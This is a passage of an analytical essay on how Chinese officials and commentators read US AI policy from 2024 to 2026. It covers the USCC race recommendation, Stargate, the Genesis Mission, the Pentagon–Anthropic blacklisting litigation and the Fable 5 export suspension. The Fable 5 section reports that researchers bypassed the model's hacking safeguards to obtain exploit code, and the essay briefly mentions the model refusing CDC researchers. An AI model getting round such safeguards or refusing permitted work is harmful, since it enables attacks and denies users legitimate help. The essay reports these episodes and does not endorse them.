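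Beijing's conduct fits this reading. It did not relax its drive for self-sufficiency when it was offered chips, as it might have if it had thought the hostility was over. The licences for nearly 900,000 chips show that Chinese companies wanted to buy, and perhaps that Beijing was willing to let some of them, but not that it had come to trust the supplier.

Chinese analysts may have learned more from the sales about how divided the American government was. The Bureau's release on the November rule includes an unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the WilmerHale lawyers took as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it. For four years Beijing had watched the Commerce Department restrict chips and then license them, while the Pentagon blacklisted the buyers. An analyst who had followed this would probably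 want to know which office was behind any new American measure before deciding what it meant.

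## American talk of an AI Manhattan Project, 2024 to 2025

The chip controls had the force of law, but in 2024 and 2025 Chinese analysts also had to interpret American announcements that presented AI as a great national project, sometimes comparing it to the atomic bomb. An advisory commission, a group of companies and the president each made such an announcement, and none proposed taking over a lab.

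### A recommendation to race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress but cannot put its own advice into effect. All 12 of its members approved its annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which it sent to Congress on 19 November 2024. The report's top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

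The commission's proposal was more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings in a system based on the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The rating could have sped up deliveries of chips and electrical equipment, but it would not have given officials any authority over companies' models.

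The evidence for urgency was thin. In its chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC found that the United States led in models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success". It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. It also reported that Chinese commentators called AlphaGo's defeat of China's top Go player in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", and that the export controls had led China's chip industry to develop faster. These findings support the claim that China wants to lead in AI and reacts strongly to American successes, but they do not establish that it was racing to build AGI.

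Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave a different justification to Axios (2025) about a week after DeepSeek's R1 model had startled American investors. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a defensible precaution, but it doesn't depend on evidence about China, so it would have justified the same programme whatever China was doing. A Chinese official who followed the same rule would have to assume that the Americans had a secret AGI project.

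Kuiken said the comparison referred to how the executive branch would contract with AI companies, as it had with industry for both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings. He left the details to the executive branch, and Congress was then preoccupied with a budget bill.

### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

On 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Stargate was a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Trump called it "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025).

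OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". But the announcement contained no commitment by the US government, and the money was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. It would have been odd for the US to let a foreign fund invest in a real weapons programme. An analyst in Beijing could learn from the announcement that Trump wanted credit for the project and that investors expected demand for AI to grow enormously.

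Ten months later, the president made the comparison himself. His executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, in charge of a platform joining government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Researchers would use the platform to design and run experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the aim is to double American scientific productivity in ten years.

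The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers available and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one of the challenges. He also had to draw up agreements with outside companies and rules on who would own their joint inventions. The order does not mention AGI or China, and it gave the government no power over any lab.

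The Genesis Mission order did not provide new money either. The words "subject to available appropriations" occur six times in it, and Sokhansanj and Arnold point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that the president cannot create funding or legal authority by executive order. Scientific American noted that the order came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. Trump's staff also did not use the Manhattan Project comparison consistently. A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), said the inspiration was the Apollo Program, a civilian project televised around the world.

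### Two Chinese readings of the order

Two Chinese commentators rejected the comparison within weeks, for different reasons. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, published in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, Zhang Zhipeng (2025) objected that the American state no longer owned the technology. During the war, Zhang wrote, Washington seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, even though companies such as DuPont did much of the work. Under the Genesis Mission, Zhang argued, the government had become a "mere tenant", queuing like any other customer for services that it did not own, control or understand. Zhang also counted six references to appropriations in the order and called it an unfunded mandate.

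Zhang's reading of the order is partly mistaken. Zhang reads "secure" in one clause as a verb, so that the energy secretary must obtain access to proprietary data. The word is an adjective, and the clause is about giving researchers safe access to several kinds of data, including the government's own. Zhang also omits that the platform would rely heavily on supercomputers in the Energy Department's laboratories. But Zhang is right about the most capable general models, which private companies own and kept under the order.

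In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that the wartime model was out of date. She wrote that the Manhattan Project was a secret effort with one clear goal, which scientists could reach by solving a known set of physical and engineering problems. AI has no such endpoint, in her view, because it improves as researchers keep revising data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use throughout the economy. She also thought no country could monopolize AI, since talent, money and open-source software cross borders. She expected a "protracted war" rather than a sprint.

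Li also listed practical obstacles: Trump had cut research budgets and had limited time left in office, the ageing grid would struggle to power the computing, and government agencies, universities and rival companies would be reluctant to share their data and inventions. She concluded that the Manhattan label was little more than a "political rallying point", but she still took the order to be aimed at China and thought that combining AI with science made sense. She made one clear error, claiming that the order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's.

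These essays are a small and skewed sample of Chinese opinion. Both appeared in English in outlets with many foreign readers, and a Chinese author who writes for Americans has some reason to play down an American programme. Li's essay is probably closer to official thinking because her institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, but she was not speaking for the ministry. An internal assessment might have covered the national laboratories, which also design nuclear weapons, in more detail. The essays are also not evidence of how Beijing took the commission's recommendation a year earlier. OpenAI had also named AGI as its aim when it announced Stargate, but only the commission wanted a government programme to build it.

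The essays show that informed Chinese readers could separate the slogan from the order. Both essays examine what the government would own, spend or be able to command, and find little. In Fearon's terms, the Manhattan comparison was cheap talk, because a president who expected nothing unusual from AI could have used it just as easily.

### Were American hawks creating the race?

The journalist Garrison Lovely made that charge in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the commission released its report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence for his claim, the report didn't include it.

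Lovely found other signs of carelessness. The commission referred to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI as both as good as people and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was unclear when the United States would have reached its goal. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

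Lovely's evidence about Chinese intentions is weaker. He relied largely on the 2017 national plan, whose target of a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030 he considered ordinary industrial ambition. Chinese officials set that target five years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what their leaders wanted in late 2024. Lovely correctly argued that the commission had not shown that China was pursuing AGI, but he did not claim to know that it was not.

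Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, went further in a comment that Lovely added to the article. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project," he wrote, relying on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently met investors, researchers and officials in China. As Gwern told it, Chinese researchers avoided risky ideas, nobody would spend a billion dollars on a training run without explicit backing from the top, and the leadership was more concerned about chips, Taiwan and the ageing population. He wrote that the Chinese were content to let Americans make the breakthroughs, then copy them and sell the results more cheaply.

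Hsu's own account of his trip was less dismissive. The people he met were confident that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and he mentioned national plans for data centres, power and domestic chips. In both versions the people he met were not panicking, but in his own they had not given up on competing.

More importantly, Gwern asked what the United States would do if it won. He argued that once Americans had built and displayed AGI, other governments would know it was possible, and Xi would declare an emergency and start a crash programme. The United States might have a year or two before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, but Gwern thought those who wanted to race had not chosen among these options. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who began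 by racing Hitler and carried on after it became clear Germany had no serious rival project.

Lovely feared that American talk of a race with China would help start one, whereas Gwern expected an American success to provoke a Chinese crash programme.

### What China did next

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement, so R1 could not have been a response to it. The commission's report had come out two months earlier, but R1's developers had almost certainly begun the work before then. R1 fits part of Gwern's description, since it followed OpenAI's first model of the same type by only a few months and was much cheaper to use. But DeepSeek had not waited for orders from the top, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been saying publicly that AGI was his goal.

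The state then became more interested in the companies. In February 2025, Xi met the heads of leading private technology firms, including Liang. In March the government announced a venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and several other advanced technologies. At a Politburo study session in April, Xi called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, and the AI Plus initiative followed in August. Alibaba said in February that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years.

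China's spending on AI applications and domestic chips continued policies older than the commission's report, and DeepSeek's success explains Beijing's sudden enthusiasm for private companies better than the commission's recommendations do. None of the published measures resembles a single crash programme to build AGI, though an American who had read the report could mistake them for the race it predicted.

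*Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper by the commission's own researchers, argues that China uses open models throughout its factories, collects industrial data from them and so depends less and less on the most advanced chips. It warns that China might gain an advantage this way even if controls on the computing used for training succeed. This kind of competition is closer to Li's protracted war than to the sprint for AGI that the commission had urged on Congress sixteen months earlier.

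There is little sign that the commission, Stargate or the Genesis Mission pushed Beijing into a race during 2025. Lovely's charge is more accurate about Washington. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing of DeepSeek's breakthrough was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Gwern's main prediction remains untested because nobody displayed an American AGI in 2025 for Xi to react to.

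### Control, money and a single goal

Zhang and Kuiken used the Manhattan Project to mean different things. Kuiken was referring to its contracts, and Zhang to the government's ownership of what the contractors built. The history supports Zhang's point. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and the plutonium.

A seizure would supply much of what Zhang thought was missing. Washington would decide what a lab trained, who could use it and what its researchers published. A reader who had dismissed the Genesis Mission because the state was only a customer would have to drop that objection, and might wonder whether the earlier comparisons with the bomb were more serious than they had seemed. But a seizure would not necessarily supply the money, because Congress would have to pay for the chips and data centres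 that investors had been financing unless the lab's revenue could cover them.

Almost all of Li's objections would still apply. A lab under federal command would still be developing a general technology with no clear endpoint, in competition with Chinese companies that publish their models. The country would not be at war, or have a single task like the one at Los Alamos, unless the president announced a military aim along with the takeover. The power grid would be no stronger. Companies, universities and agencies could become harder to persuade to share their data, since the other labs would have reason to fear that the government would take them over next.

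## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

While Zhang Zhipeng was describing the American government as a tenant of privately owned AI, the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic over the terms for using its models. The dispute became public early in 2026, and by the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, then blacklisted it instead. Chinese officials and commentators responded within weeks.

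### Two limits on use

The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on both sides' emails and the government's file. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic supplied a special version, Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the Pentagon's work. Its terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch the model off.

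In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its limits on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons.

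The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the dispute was more about whether a supplier could refuse the military anything than about how the military would use Claude.

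On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. That label bars a company's products from defence work, and officials normally reserve it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted the contradiction between calling a company essential to national security and calling it a threat.

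Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) emphasized how much Anthropic had already done for the military, including putting its models on classified networks before any other frontier lab.

### The blacklisting

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

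The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies began dropping Claude within days. The military could not drop it as quickly. It kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The official justification came after the announcement. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." An official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been close to signing a contract with it, and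 Lin drew the same conclusion.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. This was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all business with the military's suppliers, so observers had two official versions of the penalty.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two laws. Congress passed one after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier that an adversary might use to sabotage those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power.

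Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures on 26 March with a *Preliminary Injunction Order*. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, and they thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained.

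Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in public. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

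On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. They held that the 2018 law did not require one, and that Hegseth only had to be reasonable in thinking Claude might fail the military. As evidence they cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an objection by Anthropic to a planned operation. Lin's account weakens both examples. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law did require malice.

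On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Samuel Morse expected the court to grant one because it had reversed several rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

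### Contractors and Mythos

In April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials on 17 April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, also began using it. In June the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, in a separate dispute.

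The Pentagon still tried to enforce its ban. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for now. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials said the agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

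The designation under the 2018 law was still in force in late November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors who relied on Claude for government work still faced legal risk. Congress might intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill that would bar officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

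On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that it would not let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. This complaint is broader than the two limits Lin described, so Michael was either describing other terms or overstating the disagreement. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain.

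### The defence ministry's statement

On 11 March Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. According to TRT World, he said China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", and warned against giving algorithms the power to decide who lives and dies. He wanted all AI weapons kept under human control and the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) gave most prominence to his warning that the dystopia in the film The Terminator could one day come true.

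Jiang's position on autonomous weapons was close to Anthropic's. In the remarks that TRT World and Dawn quote, Jiang does not mention domestic mass surveillance, which would have been an awkward subject for a Chinese official.

The statement is official, but it is weak evidence of what the ministry had concluded from the dispute. The US was bombing Iran at the time, and the Global Times had reported that the US military used AI extensively there and in Venezuela. The ministry would probably have criticized American military AI that month even if Anthropic had signed the contract. The statement also called for human control, but the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes similar language as typical of Chinese statements on military AI.

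### What Chinese commentators made of it

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed what official, semi-official and social media writers in China said in the first weeks of the dispute. Many plainly enjoyed seeing the US government declare Anthropic a threat to national security, after the company had barred Chinese companies from using its models and Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

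Their more serious argument was that Anthropic had brought this on itself. American labs had presented their technology as vital to national security to win contracts and favourable policies, and this strengthened the state's claim to control it. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that national security had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

Many commentators also thought that a company could choose whether to work for the military but could not dictate how the military used its products. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training when its models reached certain danger thresholds. Some commentators linked this to the dispute and took it as proof that state priorities always defeat company ethics. But the promise was Anthropic's own policy on developing models, not a limit on military use, so dropping it is little evidence of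 the Pentagon's power.

US officials have long warned that Chinese companies cannot be trusted because laws such as the National Intelligence Law oblige them to help the state. Several Chinese writers turned this complaint around, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. The question is fair, but the comparison is inexact. The Cairo Review notes that Beijing has far more coercive power over its companies than Washington has, and Anthropic challenged the US government in open court and won one of its two cases.

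### New information or familiar conclusions?

These commentators probably mostly found support for what they already believed. Chinese defence specialists had treated AI as a military technology long before 2026, and Chinese officials had for years dismissed American talk of national security as a pretext. The commentators could also have drawn much the same conclusion from almost any outcome. They wrote that American labs could not refuse the military after the government punished Anthropic for rejecting Hegseth's terms, but if the company had accepted, they could have written that American labs served the military. Their view would have been hard to reconcile only with a Pentagon decision to accept the company's limits.

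A Chinese writer may also find the outcome natural because in China the state decides how the armed forces use technology, and nobody expects a private lab to have a veto on moral grounds. Such a writer will tend to see Anthropic's refusal as a brief delay.

However, the dispute did provide new information. The commentators found it striking that Washington had taken a measure against an American company that it had previously taken only against firms from adversary countries. Their glee also suggests they were surprised, since they had known Anthropic mainly as Washington's ally against China. Anyone in Beijing who assumed that the labs obeyed the state had reason to doubt it, because one lab had openly refused the defense secretary and then sued him.

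The commentators drew nearly the opposite lesson, but they wrote before either court had reached a final judgment, and by November Anthropic was still refusing uses that the Pentagon wanted. The commentators were closer to the truth about the industry as a whole. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, the state got most of what it wanted by buying elsewhere.

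On balance, the public commentary shows people fitting a surprising event into a view they already held. It is limited as evidence because the Atlantic Council attributes the arguments to "many" or "several" writers without counting them, and a social media post may represent only its author. Official media had an obvious interest in embarrassing both Washington and Anthropic, but they did not hide the complications. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported both the April ruling against the company and Anthropic's earlier win in the other court.

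Chinese officials' private conclusions are unknown. The Cairo Review says that Chinese analysts took the dispute, along with Anthropic's decision to place engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let private values override its security claims, but it names none of these analysts. The report on Mythos and the contractors says that some Chinese officials had begun to talk privately about forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who once worked on the National Security Council, says there that they realized there was a capability gap that might favour the United States. If so, they were worried about what American models could do, and perhaps not about who controlled the labs. The security minister's September essay, which named Mythos as a danger to Chinese infrastructure, supports this reading.

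An intelligence service would also have had more practical questions than the commentators did, such as how the military used Claude in Iran and which Chinese networks the NSA might attack with Mythos. The dispute made some of this public, since the court file describes the security clearances, contracts and testing that put Claude on military systems. An analyst who was unsure how closely a frontier lab worked with the military would probably have found these details more useful than the argument about the two limits.

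The dispute revealed almost nothing about when AGI might arrive, because neither side's position depended on it arriving soon. Amodei argued that existing models were too unreliable for some tasks, and Hegseth wanted to use those models immediately.

### How close it came to a seizure

Hegseth's threat on 24 February was the closest the government came to taking control of Anthropic in this dispute. If he had carried it out, the government would have compelled access to Claude without seizing the company. Anthropic would have had to supply Claude without the two limits, but its managers would still have decided what to train next and whom else to sell to. Complying might have required little technical work, because the limits were in the contract, unless Claude's training had also made it refuse some tasks, as in jhallard's scenario.

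Instead, the government used the designation to tell officials and contractors to stop using Anthropic's models. Hegseth also banned military suppliers from doing any business with the company, which was potentially more destructive than ordering it to supply Claude. Lin found that the government's measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. But the ban gave the government no say over the company's research.

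The Cairo Review also judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that disputes like this one make it plausible. It expects the state's position to harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. The Mythos case only partly supports that prediction. Officials needed Mythos more than they had needed Claude in February, but they made exceptions to their own ban.

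They could do so because Anthropic was willing to cooperate. It briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and it committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. In February it had refused the Pentagon's terms, but other companies were ready to take its place. The government never needed anything during the dispute that only Anthropic could supply and that Anthropic would not give it.

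## The Fable 5 suspension, equity stakes and the White House accord, 2026

The Commerce Department wanted more limits on Anthropic's models in June, after the Pentagon had wanted fewer in February. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous hacking tasks, and Mythos 5 has fewer because its users are defending important software. Three days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both, although it had no stake in the company and no say in its management.

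### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

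The order was a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Amodei. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relaying Bloomberg in *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭”* (2026), reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick relied on a rule against exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that the letter mentioned the risk from military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

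The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research.

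Lutnick began to relax the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious security failures, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

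Lutnick wrote in announcing the settlement that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", the Miami Herald reports. Anthropic had been free to release the model on 9 June without approval.

### Competing explanations for the order

People close to the events disagreed about why the government acted. 鲍 (Bao)'s *上线仅四日就遭下架，Fable 5和Mythos 5被美政府列出口管制* cites an American official who told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take weeks. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release.

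Semafor's sources emphasized China instead. According to 林 (Lin) in *美國管制Anthropic最新AI模型出口*, they said officials feared that a Chinese organization would get hold of the model and reverse-engineer it. Anthropic replied that Chinese users had never come up in its talks with the government, and that it already barred users in China. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, blamed the company for refusing to cooperate and said the government had acted reluctantly.

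The settlement fits a worry about hacking better than one about copying. The new classifier blocks certain answers from Fable 5, but a Chinese company could still train its own model on the rest. If officials had mainly feared copying, they would probably have asked for something else before letting the model back on sale. They may, however, have had both worries and settled for a remedy to one.

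A foreign analyst could not have known in June which explanation was right, and the order would have looked much the same under each. None of the explanations involves a forecast of AGI.

### Early access and the NSA

Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to rule out such a measure. It told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which officials are to identify through classified tests of hacking ability. The order said that nothing in the section on the scheme authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance. Commerce then required a licence for Fable 5 under an older export law, so that provision did not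 protect Anthropic.

The order let the NSA director decide which models it covers. In the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and advise on its use. One person close to the arrangement thought it would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers worked on live operations or whether the agency had used Mythos in any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

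Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, retells an August New York Times report that the NSA's experiments with Mythos included a search for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official said giving up Mythos would amount to unilateral disarmament.

A Chinese planner who read these reports alongside the June order could conclude that every powerful American model would reach the NSA up to a month before anyone else outside the lab had it. That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the order's text, since participation is voluntary and the order allows for limits on how the government uses a model.

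Beijing already believed that the NSA attacked Chinese infrastructure. In October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Ministry of State Security claimed to have proof that the agency had hacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. In August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to American charges of Chinese hacking by repeating the accusation and saying that Washington was preparing for possible large-scale destructive attacks. The Global Times report, *China rejects US cyber smear*, does not quote him on Mythos. In his September essay, Chen Yixin named Mythos but accused nobody of using it against China, perhaps because he had no evidence, or because he did not want the NSA to know what his ministry could detect.

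The reports about the NSA therefore did little to change how Beijing saw American intentions. They were more informative about the labs, because a company that had sued the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models was apparently sending engineers to help the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

### Shares, audits and a legal brake

Trump's talk in June of a "partnership" with the labs, and Altman's discussions about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, would have reminded Chinese officials of their own methods. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. An official used to such arrangements would pay more attention to the rights attached to an American stake than to its size. He might overestimate those rights, since Washington took no board seat with its stake in Intel.

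On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force and involved no shares. Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Beijing could learn more from the choice of an intelligence chief than from the accord, since a president who saw AI mainly as a commercial matter would have had other candidates.

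The labs wanted something stronger than the accord. In its statement protesting the June order, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. After the suspension, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

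If a law of this kind required officials to publish the test that a model failed, an analyst in Beijing could tell whether a later intervention was a safety decision or a political one. In June, the government did not release the letter, and analysts had only conflicting accounts from several unnamed officials.

### Chinese readings of the suspension

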